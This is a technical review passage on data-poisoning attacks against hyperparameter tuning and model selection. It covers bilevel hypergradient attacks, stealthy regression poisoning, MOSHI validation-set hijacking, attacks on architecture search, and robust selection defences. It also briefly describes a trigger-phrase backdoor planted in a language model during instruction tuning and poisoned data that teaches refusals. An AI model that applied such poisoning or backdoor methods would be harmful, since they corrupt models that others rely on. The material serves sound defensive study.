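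Reverse-mode differentiation removes that requirement. It treats training as a chain of $T$ steps, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla_wL(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After running the chain forwards, the evaluator sets $u_T=\nabla_wV(w_T)$ and works backwards from the last step to the first:

$$u_t=\big(I-\eta\nabla_w^2L(w_t)\big)\,u_{t+1}$$

The vector $u_t$ records how much the final validation loss would change if the weights at step $t$ had been slightly different. The poison influences every step, so its hypergradient is the sum of its effects on all of them:

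$$\nabla_PV=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\nabla_P\nabla_wL(w_t)\big)^\top u_{t+1}$$

The same backward pass yields the hypergradient for $\lambda$. Too few steps give a poor approximation, while too many can overfit the validation examples.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compare the computing resources that four methods need. In the table, $d$ is the number of weights and $q$ is the number of values that the attacker and learner adjust, nearly all of which are poisoned pixels. $T_c$ is the number of training steps needed for convergence, and $\kappa$, the condition number, measures how much the curvature of the training loss varies between directions.

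| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with | Needs converged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the Hessian | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | Yes |
| Conjugate gradients | $(T_c+\sqrt{\kappa})\,d$ | $q+d$ | Yes |
| Reverse mode | $Td$ | $q+Td$ | No |
| Forward mode | $qTd$ | $qd$ | No |

Forward mode computes the derivatives during training and needs no backward pass, but its running time is proportional to $q$. The attacker in these experiments adjusts 350 images at once, so $q$ is about 274,000 for the smaller images and over a million for the larger ones. The group therefore chose reverse mode.

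The full attack begins with copies of training images whose labels the attacker has flipped. The labels then stay as they are. In each round, the algorithm resets the weights, trains for $T$ steps, runs the backward pass, and updates both sides:

$$P\leftarrow\Pi\big(P+\alpha\nabla_PV\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\Pi\big(\lambda-\alpha\nabla_\lambda V\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any out-of-range value to the nearest end of its permitted range. In practice, the algorithm adjusts the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps the penalty positive. After 120 to 180 rounds, the algorithm freezes the batch of 350 images and starts on the next. For the largest network, one repetition of one experiment takes five batches of 120 rounds, or 600 training runs, each with a backward pass.

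### When the attacker can ignore the learner's reply

The update for $P$ uses the gradient at the current $\lambda$, as though the learner would never react. This can still be right because of the envelope theorem, a standard result in optimisation, even though it looks like the mistake the method is meant to correct.

Write $V(\lambda,P)$ for the validation loss after training, and $\lambda^*(P)$ for the learner's best reply to $P$. If the attacker changes $P$ slightly and the learner retunes, the loss changes at the rate

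$$\frac{d}{dP}V\big(\lambda^*(P),P\big)=\frac{\partial V}{\partial P}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial\lambda}\,\frac{d\lambda^*}{dP}$$

The second term is the effect of the learner retuning $\lambda$ in response to the attack. If $\lambda^*$ lies inside its permitted range, it minimizes $V$, which is smooth in $\lambda$, so $\partial V/\partial\lambda=0$ and the term is zero. The term is usually zero at an end of the range too, because a small change in $P$ does not move $\lambda^*$. The attacker can therefore find the best direction in which to change $P$ without predicting how the learner will retune.

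In 2021, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the learner's value of $\lambda$. In 2023, they described one who also knows the procedure that selects it. With a shared validation loss, an attacker who sees the new $\lambda$ after every small step gains nothing from also knowing the procedure. Over large steps, the learner's choice of $\lambda$ in reply does matter, and the theorem applies only approximately to the algorithm, which moves $\lambda$ by a single step per round and does not search for the best reply.

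The shortcut fails when the attacker has a different aim. The attacker's gain then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dP}=\frac{\partial A}{\partial P}+\frac{\partial A}{\partial\lambda}\,\frac{d\lambda^*}{dP}$$

and there is no reason for $\partial A/\partial\lambda$ to be zero at the point that is best for the learner. Suppose the courier firm's attacker cares only about a remote district where deliveries take 15 minutes, and wants the firm's estimate to be as far below 15 as possible, so that $A=\tfrac12(w-15)^2$. Let the poisoned average be $m=12$, to which the firm has replied with $\lambda=0.2$ and an estimate of 10. With $\lambda$ fixed, lowering $m$ seems to help the attacker at a rate of about 4.2 per minute. In fact it achieves nothing, because the firm would lower $\lambda$ and return to 10. The second term is equal to the first and has the opposite sign.

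Computing $d\lambda^*/dP$ takes much more computation because it requires second derivatives of the validation loss through the whole of training. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that a similar procedure solves the general problem, in which the two sides have different aims. If that means the same paired updates, each side would respond to the other's current choice, and the attacker would miss any attack that works by steering the tuning.

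The paper considers a learner who tunes after the poisoning, but the learned $\lambda$ in its results comes from the paired updates. It describes no separate search for the best $\lambda$ once the poison is final, which such a learner would run.

### Tests on three image tasks

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do retune the penalty in one demonstration. They drew 32 training points from two overlapping clouds in the plane and added one poisoned point with the wrong label. Without a penalty, the poisoned point could rotate the classifier's boundary a lot, but with a penalty of $\lambda=20$ the boundary barely moved. They then placed the poisoned point at many positions and, for each, compared a range of penalties on 64 clean validation points. The best penalty was much larger where the poisoned point could do more harm.

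The main 2023 experiments use three two-class tasks: handwritten zeros against eights (from the MNIST collection), trousers against pullovers (Fashion-MNIST), and aeroplanes against frogs (CIFAR-10). Each task has 5,000 training images and a trusted validation set of 500 images (1,000 for CIFAR-10). The attacker replaces up to 35% of the training images (1,750), in steps of 7 percentage points. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

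For logistic regression, the authors compared four ways of setting the penalty and built a separate attack against each:

- no penalty
- a very large constant penalty, for example $\lambda=1{,}000$ on the digits
- the penalty that five-fold cross-validation selects on clean data
- a penalty learned jointly with the poison on the trusted validation set

The third of these is the fixed-setting worst case, which the authors consider similar to the set-up of Xiao and colleagues. It did about as badly as having no penalty, with test error that was low on clean data and rose steeply with the amount of poison. With the large constant penalty, the error rose only modestly under attack but was higher from the start, most of all on CIFAR-10. The learned penalty came close to the better choice in each condition, with an error similar to the unpenalised model's when there was no attack and to the heavily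 penalised model's under heavy poisoning.

The 2023 paper presents these errors as curves, while the 2020 version gives figures for a network trained on 512 images to tell dogs from fish. With a penalty close to zero, the network's test error reached 12% when 16.6% of the training images were poisoned. With a learned penalty, the error rose moderately and levelled off once about 10% of the images were poisoned.

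The learned penalty grew as the attacker added poison, then levelled off. The growth fits the courier example, in which the firm responds to an inflated average with a larger $\lambda$. The levelling off means that a stronger penalty eventually loses more accuracy than it saves. The L1 penalty protected about as well as L2, even though L1 regularisation does not in general make a learner stable. The paper attributes this protection to the trusted validation set.

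They also checked which features the models relied on, the main concern of Xiao and colleagues. The overlap between the most heavily weighted pixels before and after the attack shrank in every case. A large penalty preserved the most overlap, and the learned penalty generally preserved less than the large one but more than no penalty. Choosing the penalty to minimise validation error therefore made the features less stable than a large penalty would have, so an organisation that uses the selected features to explain its decisions has less protection than the error curves suggest.

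The neural networks in the 2023 study have two hidden layers and between 25,393 and 198,785 weights. The authors left out the penalty tuned on clean data because searching for a separate penalty for each layer would have taken too much computation. The remaining settings behaved as they had for logistic regression, and the learned penalty made an even larger difference. One penalty per layer gave almost the same error as a single penalty. The penalties on the second hidden layer and the output layer grew faster in response to the attack than the one on the first hidden layer, and the authors infer that the later layers are more vulnerable.

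### A larger trusted set does not always help

A larger validation set should let the learner choose $\lambda$ more accurately, but in these experiments the attacker also knows the validation set and uses it to design the poison. If the set has only a few hundred images, the poison may do much more harm on those images than on new ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the validation set and found that a larger one could raise or lower test error. Without a penalty, a larger set raised test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because it made the poison more effective on new images, but size hardly mattered on Fashion-MNIST. With a learned penalty, smaller sets gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a higher one on CIFAR-10. At every size, test error was lower with a learned penalty than with none.

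A small trusted set has an advantage only if the attacker aims solely at that set, so this advantage is not a good reason for an organisation to keep its set small. An attacker with other clean images of the same kind could measure the damage on those as well, and the poison would then carry over better to new data. Against this attacker, a small set would give the learner a noisy choice of $\lambda$ with no compensating benefit. The attacker's objective would also differ from the learner's, so the envelope shortcut would not apply exactly and the strongest attack would be harder to compute.

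### Is the fixed-setting figure too pessimistic?

The group is right in principle that constant hyperparameters give an "overly pessimistic view" of a learner that retunes well on trusted data. The experiments measure how much worse the worst case is with fixed hyperparameters than with retuned ones, but several features of the experiments make the size of that difference uncertain.

Both figures are errors under the best attack that a local search found, so each may be lower than the true worst case. The search is probably harder against a learner that retunes, because $\lambda$ changes while the attacker is adjusting the images. Optimising the images in batches makes this worse. At 35% poison, four-fifths of the poisoned images come from earlier batches, which the attacker optimised against penalties chosen when there was less poison. In the fixed-penalty experiments, the attacker optimises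 every batch against the penalty used in the final model. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from a weaker attack rather than a better defence.

The results also show an error in the opposite direction. At high levels of poison, the networks with a learned penalty did slightly worse than those with the large constant penalty. A learner that always found the best setting could not have a higher worst-case error than one using the large penalty, because that penalty was within its permitted range. The paper attributes the difference to the local search settling on poor values of $\lambda$. The learned-penalty curve thus contains one error that makes it too high and another that probably makes it too low, and the curve doesn't show which is larger. Running the attack from many different starting points, including the poison built against the other penalties, and searching for the best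 $\lambda$ after each run would help separate the two errors.

It is unclear whether tuning is a good use of the trusted validation set. The set has five hundred clean images, a tenth as many as the training set. A learner could discard the untrusted data and train on those images alone, and no poison in the training set could then affect it. The result might be quite accurate on a task as easy as telling zeros from eights. The study did not test this option, so its experiments do not establish that retuning beats the simplest alternative. The study acknowledges that specialised algorithms could use trusted data in other ways, but it aimed to show that an ordinary technique already helps.

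The comparison with Xiao and colleagues is also indirect, because the group did not repeat their malware experiment, which used much smaller training sets and keyword counts as features. The group's results make it likely that retuning would have reduced the 20% error, though by an unknown amount.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. The experiments ran on a single computer with two consumer graphics cards, and the largest network was tiny by today's standards. The attack needs hundreds of complete training runs, and its memory use grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training steps. If a model costs millions of dollars to train once, an evaluator could not run this test, and the model's owner could not afford to retrain it for many values of $\lambda$. The owner may well keep the value chosen before the attack, which would make the figure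 measured with $\lambda$ fixed more realistic for such models.

In 2021, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advised organisations that train on possibly untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly. The advice is sound for an organisation that has trusted data to tune on. Without such data, each retuning gives an attacker another chance to influence the hyperparameters.

### Poison made to look ordinary

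The attacks described so far are designed only to do damage, and the learner trains on all the data it receives. A real organisation may inspect its data and remove suspicious examples. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who anticipates this in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as an interest rate, and the attacker can change the recorded quantities by small or large amounts.

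The problem again has two objectives, but now both belong to the attacker, who wants high damage and a low risk of detection:

$$\max_P\;\alpha\,V\big(w^*(P)\big)-(1-\alpha)\,R(P)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the attacker's priorities. At 1 only damage counts, and at lower values the attacker cares more about staying hidden. To define the risk $R$, the authors take the regression line fitted to clean data and the typical distance $\sigma$ of clean points from it. For a single poisoned point at distance $r$ from that line, their definition works out as

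$$R=\tfrac14\,(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$$

This measure is zero when the point lies $\sigma$ above or below the line, where an ordinary noisy point might be, and it rises quickly further out. If it were lowest on the line itself, minimizing it would move the poison to where it does little harm. The two objectives are also rescaled, because otherwise the risk term can dominate and the poison jumps from extreme values to harmless ones.

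The experiments ran the attack on four data sets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, with up to 45% poison. Stealthier poison did less damage to an undefended model. But when the attacker gave most weight to stealth ($\alpha=0.1$), most of the published defences tested left the model with a higher error than it would have had with no defence. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and keeps the training points with the smallest errors. With enough inconspicuous poison, the fitted line moves towards the poisoned points, so the clean points look like outliers and TRIM removes them.

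These experiments hold the hyperparameters constant, a practice the same group had criticised. Cross-validation on clean data selected a very small $\lambda$, so the experiments use $\lambda = 0$ throughout. The 2026 results therefore do not show whether a penalty retuned on trusted data would reduce the damage from stealthy poison. It might not, because a penalty helps only when the poison makes the weights too large, and the attacker may be able to shift the line in other ways.

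Most of the defences' hyperparameters were also kept constant. Several defences need to know how many points to remove, and the authors had them remove 40% of the data at every level of poison. When only 10% of the data are poisoned, at least three-quarters of the removed points must be clean, so some of the harm may come from the setting rather than the method. The authors used one value on the grounds that a defender cannot know the true fraction. Even knowing it is not always enough. In a synthetic example, they told TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still failed once these made up more than about 24% of the data.

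DUTI, a defence that uses trusted data, did well on three of the four data sets but poorly on the Boston house prices. It had only 8 trusted examples there and between 48 and 296 on the others. Eight may be too few, although the data sets also differ in other ways.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose another defence, BayesClean, which needs no trusted data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression that learns a quantity equivalent to the penalty and an estimate of the noise from the training data, including the poison. It then rejects points that lie too far from the prediction, relative to the model's uncertainty. Poison that disagrees with the clean data raises the estimated noise, so the uncertainty grows as the attacker adds points. BayesClean did better than most of its rivals once the poison exceeded 20 to 30% of the data.

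BayesClean thus retunes on poisoned data, and it still did well. However, the attacker in these tests did not know which defence was in use and optimised the poison against an undefended model. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could choose points to affect both the noise estimate and the regression line.

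## Can an attacker turn the tuning step against the learner?

Retuning on trusted data worked because the attacker could read the validation examples but not change them. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021), a statistics paper on choosing variables from contaminated data, calls it "awkward" to assume clean validation data when the training data are contaminated. Both sets often come from the same users, websites or sensors, so an attacker who can reach one can probably reach the other. If the attacker changes the validation data too, the tuning rule ranks the settings by a score the attacker has partly determined.

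### Poison in every split

Cross-validation is especially vulnerable because, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warned, its training and validation data come from the same pool. Suppose a pool of 1,000 messages includes 50 from a spammer, all containing the same odd phrase and falsely labeled "legitimate". In five-fold cross-validation, each validation part contains about 10 of these messages and the matching training part about 40. A filter with a weak penalty learns from the 40 that the phrase marks legitimate mail, so it classifies the other 10 as legitimate, matching their false labels, while a filter with a strong penalty gives the phrase little weight and classifies them as spam.

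Suppose that over the five rounds the weak penalty makes 57 errors on the 950 honest messages and none on the spammer's, while the strong penalty makes 38 errors on the honest messages and 50 on the spammer's. The totals are 57 and 88, so cross-validation picks the weak penalty, even though its error on honest mail is 6%, compared with 4% for the strong penalty. The poison lowers $\lambda$ here, the opposite of its effect when the validation data were trusted. The false reports in the first spam example raised $\lambda$, so an attacker can move the penalty in either direction.

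Random mistakes do much less harm to the choice. If someone flips a random fraction $\rho$ of the validation labels in a two-class task, a classifier with true error $e$ has an expected measured error of

$$\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e$$

For $\rho$ below one half, a classifier with a higher true error still has a higher measured error. The differences in measured error shrink, so the learner needs more examples to detect them. To change the ranking of the candidates, an attacker needs examples on which they disagree.

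Some attackers do not need to tamper with the validation data. A backdoor leaves the model's behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged, so it does not show up in the validation score, and tuning for that score can strengthen it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters, using the phrase "James Bond" as the trigger. The attack succeeded 92.8% of the time after ten passes over the data and 21.4% of the time after two, but validation accuracy was 4.5% lower after two passes. If training stopped only when validation accuracy peaked, it would continue well past the point where the backdoor takes hold.

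### How far hold-out selection can go wrong

If the learner picks the candidate with the fewest validation errors, there is a limit to the damage. Suppose the attacker replaces a fraction $r$ of the validation examples. Let $c(h)$ be the error rate of candidate $h$ on the clean examples that remain and $p(h)$ its error rate on the attacker's examples. The chosen candidate $\hat h$ has a total error no higher than that of $h^*$, the best candidate on the clean examples:

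$$(1-r)\,c(\hat h)+r\,p(\hat h)\;\le\;(1-r)\,c(h^*)+r\,p(h^*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$c(\hat h)-c(h^*)\;\le\;\frac{r}{1-r}\big(p(h^*)-p(\hat h)\big)\;\le\;\frac{r}{1-r}$$

where the last step holds because error rates lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who controls 5% of the validation set can therefore cost the learner at most 5.3 percentage points on the clean examples. To reach the limit, the attacker needs examples that the best candidate always gets wrong and the chosen one always gets right, like the 50 messages above. The same argument covers cross-validation, which counts every example once, but there the candidates have also trained on poison, and the limit only compares them with each other. On new data, ordinary sampling error comes on top.

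The limit shows how much validation mail the spammer in the earlier table of invented error rates has to control. Under attack 1, the third setting has 27 points more error than the strong penalty, so the spammer needs at least 21% of the validation mail to get it chosen. With smaller shares, the provider's worst case lies between the values found before:

| Share of validation mail the spammer controls | Largest gap the spammer can hide | Highest possible error |
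|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 25% |
| 5% | 5.3 points | 30% |
| 10% | 11.1 points | 35% |
| 20% | 25 points | 40% |
| 25% | 33.3 points | 45% |

Committing to the strong penalty gives 30%. Retuning does better than that when the validation mail is clean, no better at 5% corruption, and possibly worse at 10%.

No selection rule that has to name one candidate can improve on $r/(1-r)$ in general. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out the classic argument for this, by Kearns and Li. Suppose two candidates disagree only about one kind of message, which makes up 1/19 of all mail, or 5.3%. An attacker who controls 5% of the data sends that message with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies make up 95% of 5.3%, which is also 5%, so the learner sees the message equally often with each label and has to guess which candidate is right. A wrong guess adds 5.3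 percentage points of error.

The limit rises if the attacker can choose which honest examples to overwrite, because the remaining ones may not be typical. Replacing a fraction $r$ of the set changes each candidate's measured error by at most $r$, so the chosen candidate can be up to $2r$ worse than the best one on the original set, or 10 points at 5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the same two values, $r/(1-r)$ and $2r$, as the best achievable errors for learners that must output a fixed classifier. Randomised predictions halve the first value, to 2.6 points at 5%. In the example with two candidates, the learner can toss a coin whenever the disputed message arrives. In general the method needs random mixtures of majority votes, and Blanc proves that mixing the original candidates is not enough. The guarantee assumes that some function in the class makes no errors,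 which is rarely true of a few trained models.

### One example can be enough

Many engineers rank candidates by validation loss instead of error rate. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy $-\log P(y\mid x)$, has no upper limit, so a single example can outweigh all the others if the model gives its recorded label a probability near zero.

A spammer can make tuning select a worse filter by corrupting just one of 1,000 validation messages. In this example, a good filter starts with an average validation loss of 0.1 and a poor, heavily penalised one with 0.6. The spammer replaces one message with a text that repeats a single word 10,000 times. If the good filter gives that word a weight of 0.1, its score for the message is about 1,000. With the opposite label, the loss is also about 1,000, which raises the good filter's average to 1.1. The poor filter's weights are close to zero, so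 its average barely changes and tuning selects it.

Clipping, which counts any loss above $B$ as $B$, restores a limit:

$$c(\hat h)-c(h^*)\;\le\;\frac{r\,B}{1-r}$$

Here $c$ is the average clipped loss on clean examples. With $r=5\%$ and $B=4.6$, which is the loss when a model gives the true label a probability of 1%, the limit is 0.24, more than twice the good filter's average loss. A lower $B$ tightens the limit but hides the difference between a model that is slightly wrong and one that is confidently wrong, which is often the reason for using cross-entropy.

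### MOSHI, an attack on the validation set alone

Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026), in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, built an attack called MOSHI that changes only the validation set, leaving the training data, trained candidates and selection code unaltered. The attacker chooses a quantity to increase, called the hijack metric, and generates validation examples that make candidates with low values of it score badly. They tested the attack with four hijack metrics, which were loss on unaltered validation data, prediction time, energy use estimated with a chip simulator, and the number of active neurons, a rough proxy for energy use.

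The generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an example into a short code and the other reconstructs the example from it. Once trained, the second network can turn random codes into new examples. Its usual training loss has a reconstruction term and a term $L_{\text{KL}}$ that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. MOSHI subtracts a third term and squares the result:

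$$\Big(L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{KL}}-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\alpha_c\,L(h_c,S_{\text{gen}})\Big)^2$$

The sum runs over the candidates $C$, and $L(h_c,S_{\text{gen}})$ is the loss of candidate $c$ on the generated examples. The weight $\alpha_c$ is 0 for the candidate with the highest hijack metric and 1 for the one with the lowest, so the objective rewards the generator for raising the losses of the candidates the attacker does not want. The square weakens this effect because the expression is smallest when the third term equals the sum of the other two, and it grows again if the third term increases further. A better objective might therefore give a stronger attack.

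The attacker has the trained candidates in the white-box setting, but in the black-box setting knows only their architectures and trains substitutes. *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, states that the attacker knows the training data in both settings, so even the black-box attacker is well informed.

The candidates were 180 simple networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), 42 larger ones for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 16 for one-second recordings of spoken words (Speech Commands). The main results compare the model chosen on a fully replaced validation set with the one chosen on the unaltered set. A ratio above 1 means the hijack metric went up, as the attacker wanted.

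| Attacker's knowledge | Hijack metric | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Loss on honest data | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| White-box | Prediction time | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| White-box | Energy | 1.24 | 1.01 | not tested |
| White-box | Active neurons | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Black-box | Loss on honest data | 21.27 | 1.18 | 2.32 |
| Black-box | Prediction time | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
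| Black-box | Energy | 1.24 | 1.01 | not tested |
| Black-box | Active neurons | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The attack reliably made the learner choose a model with a higher loss, but it controlled the other metrics poorly. On MNIST the chosen model was almost four times as slow, but on the other two tasks the white-box attack on prediction time led to a model 20 to 23% faster. On Speech Commands, the attack meant to increase the number of active neurons reduced it by 37%.

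Even the MNIST results are weak evidence that an attacker can choose which kind of harm to cause. Petrucci and colleagues note that every attack on MNIST led to the same model, whichever metric it targeted. That model's loss is 21 times the honest model's, which is hard to reconcile with Pajola and colleagues' statement that attacks on the other metrics had a negligible effect on classification performance.

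The longer paper reports an average success rate of 75%, but it counts any increase in the metric as a success. On the full CIFAR-10 grid, for example, the black-box attack on prediction time counts as a 100% success with a ratio of 1.001. Chance could also explain many of the successes. If the validation set were pure noise, the choice among the 180 candidates would be more or less arbitrary, and an arbitrary choice is worse than the best one 179 times out of 180. The study has no control with a pure-noise validation set, though one would be useful because the generated examples bear little resemblance to real digits, photographs or speech.

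Complete replacement is also an extreme case. At $r=1$ the limit $r/(1-r)$ is infinite, and the learner has no honest validation data to tune on. The experiments with partial replacement, from 10% upwards, are more realistic. On the two image tasks, replacing the whole set had no clear advantage over replacing part of it. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because these learners choose hyperparameters by loss, which a few extreme examples can dominate. On Speech Commands the results were erratic and often unfavourable to the attacker. All the experiments use a single hold-out split, and Pajola and colleagues leave cross-validation for future work.

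### Attacks on automated search

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, leaves more choices to the tuning rule, including the network's architecture. The best-known results on poisoning it are less alarming than MOSHI's. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked DARTS, which trains one large network containing every candidate operation and keeps those with the highest learned weights. They poisoned up to 10% of the CIFAR-10 images used in the search, then retrained the resulting architecture on clean data so that any loss of accuracy came only from the choice of architecture.

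Without an attack, DARTS found architectures with 97.20% accuracy, against 96.88% for architectures drawn at random. An optimised poison, which made barely visible changes to images with correct labels, left accuracy between 97.03% and 97.26%. Flipping 5% of labels at random did more damage, lowering accuracy to 96.20%, below that of the randomly drawn architectures. Random flips do not change a ranking by error rate, but DARTS trains on the corrupted labels while it searches. Its architectures became simpler, with few of the operations that extract features from images.

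Even so, the loss was only one percentage point. When the group ran DARTS in reverse to look for the worst architectures it could produce, those architectures still reached 93.46%. As in the spam table, the worst candidate in the search limits the harm, which is a reason to leave out disastrous candidates. However, a smaller search may miss the best setting.

An attacker who can add candidates removes this protection. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) inserted useless operations into the list used by ENAS, another search program. The attack needed no knowledge of the data. A follow-up, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (2021), found that two operations were enough, compared with 300 in the earlier method. One was a layer that erases everything passing through it. These attacks require access to the configuration of the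 search, so ordinary software security is the natural defence.

Automated tuning can create a risk even when no attacker interferes with it. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021) found that architectures chosen by automated search tend to be more vulnerable to several kinds of attack than conventional ones. The search optimises accuracy but not robustness. Systems that retune continuously on live data may be at greater risk, but *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests poisoning of such a system for network traffic, describes their security as "sparsely studied".

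Programs that choose training examples for language models have a similar weakness. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026), the attacker writes examples that teach a model to refuse requests and adapts them to score well with the selection program. When one such program kept the top 15% of the data, the poisoned examples' share rose to more than five times its original level, while the share of unadapted ones less than doubled. Selecting the same amount of data at random left the share almost unchanged and reduced refusals from 19% to 1%. Random selection is thus an effective defence, but it gives up any benefit the selection program was meant to provide.

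### More robust ways to choose

The false examples in MOSHI look nothing like real ones, so a detector might remove them. Petrucci and colleagues suggested this defense but did not test it, and they expect later attacks to produce more realistic examples. Such a detector would not have caught the spammer's false reports, since they were real messages with wrong labels.

Another option is to leave the data alone and change the score. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) argues that ordinary hold-out validation and cross-validation are unusable with outliers, because both rely on an average, and that the learner should minimise a robust estimate of the risk. Trimming is the simplest. The trimmed prediction error in *Robust subset selection* (2020) drops the largest squared errors and averages the rest:

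$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)n}\sum_{i=1}^{(1-\alpha)n}e_{(i)}^2$$

The errors are sorted from smallest to largest, and the top fraction $\alpha$ is dropped. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) used 20% of a contaminated data set for validation and dropped the largest tenth of the losses. In ten trials, the resulting score closely tracked the error on clean test data.

Those outliers did not come from an attacker trying to mislead the score, and trimming can distort the score even on clean data. If 10% of messages are spam and the provider trims 10%, a filter that lets everything through has all its errors removed and gets a perfect score. Trimming can also hurt on corrupt data. *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) ranks batches of data by how contaminated they seem. When the recorded outcomes were corrupt, robust regression gave the best ranking with an untrimmed training loss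 and the worst with a trimmed one.

The median offers a stronger guarantee. A plain median of the errors would be useless for classification, since it is zero for every classifier that is right more than half the time. Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018), in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*, instead divide the validation examples into $V$ blocks, compute the average difference in loss between two candidates within each block, and take the median over the blocks. They then choose the candidate whose worst comparison with any rival is mildest:

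$$\hat m=\arg\min_m\max_{m'}\;\operatorname{median}_{v}\;\big(\text{average loss of }m-\text{average loss of }m'\text{ in block }v\big)$$

A corrupted example, however extreme, can spoil only one block, so the median is safe as long as most blocks are clean. For models that predict quantities, Kwon and colleagues prove that the chosen candidate does nearly as well as the best one, up to a remainder proportional to $V/N$, where $N$ is the size of the data set.

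The theorem requires at least three blocks per outlier and at most $N/8$ blocks, so it covers corruption of up to one example in 24, or about 4%. With 1,000 examples and 40 outliers, it requires at least 120 blocks. Some may contain only two or three examples, which makes their averages noisy. Since $V$ grows with the number of outliers, the remainder grows in proportion to the corrupted fraction, much as $r/(1-r)$ does. The method keeps the damage small for an unbounded loss but doesn't remove it. It also trains each candidate on less than a quarter of the data.

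Kwon and colleagues used the procedure to tune the LASSO's penalty with 1,000 examples, 2,000 features and 40 blocks. The theorem guarantees protection against 13 outliers in this setting, and the procedure matched the best available candidate with up to 48. However, half of these outliers were noisy examples that still followed the true relationship, and the rest were identical extreme values rather than examples designed to favour a particular candidate.

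### When nobody knows how much of the data is corrupt

Each of these defences has its own setting, either the fraction to trim or the number of blocks, whose best value depends on the amount of corruption. If the provider used the corrupted validation data to choose that value, the original problem would return.

For some problems, the learner can avoid this difficulty. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) considers methods that estimate an unknown quantity and take an assumed corruption level $\beta$ as input. If $\beta$ is at least the true level $\alpha$, the estimate $x_\beta$ lies within a known distance $f(\beta)$ of the truth, though a high $\beta$ makes the estimate inaccurate. If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, there is no guarantee.

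Their procedure runs the method for a range of values of $\beta$ and picks the smallest one, $\hat\beta$, whose estimate is compatible with the estimates for all higher values:

$$d(x_{\hat\beta},x_\beta)\le f(\hat\beta)+f(\beta)\quad\text{for every }\beta\ge\hat\beta$$

Suppose the courier firm assumes 20%, 5% and 1% corruption, with guaranteed errors of 2, 0.5 and 0.2 minutes, and estimates average delivery times of 10.5, 9.8 and 12 minutes. The first two estimates differ by 0.7, which is within the allowed 2.5. The third differs from the second by 2.2, which is more than the allowed 0.7, so the firm rejects the 1% assumption and reports 9.8.

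The true level always passes the test, so $\hat\beta\le\alpha$ and $f(\hat\beta)\le f(\alpha)$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x_{\hat\beta}$ to the truth is at most $f(\hat\beta)+f(\alpha)+f(\alpha)$, which is at most $3f(\alpha)$. Not knowing the corruption level therefore at most triples the guaranteed error. A variant that is harder to compute only doubles it, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the factor of two in general.

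The procedure needs a known guarantee $f$, which exists for estimating an average but not for choosing $\lambda$ in a neural network. It can also fail when both the amount of corruption and the spread of the data are unknown. For example, if 90% of the values are zero and 10% are large, the large values may be corruption or a genuine part of widely spread data. No algorithm can tell these cases apart without a limit on either the corruption or the spread.

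Setting the assumed corruption level too high may do little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most methods performed almost equally well at every assumed level. One got worse when the assumed level was too low, and none got much worse when it was too high.

It is much harder to know how accurate the result is. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study the average of normally distributed data of which up to 5% may be corrupt. If the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$ is known, the width of the best confidence interval is of the order of the first expression below. If it is unknown, the width is of the order of the second:

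$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\epsilon\qquad\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}}$$

With 10,000 examples and no corruption, these are 0.01 and 0.33, leaving constants aside. The possibility of corruption is enough to cause this gap, because a contaminated sample can look just like a clean one with a different average. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap when there are many averages to estimate at once, and gives evidence that computing the best confidence set is infeasible in that setting.

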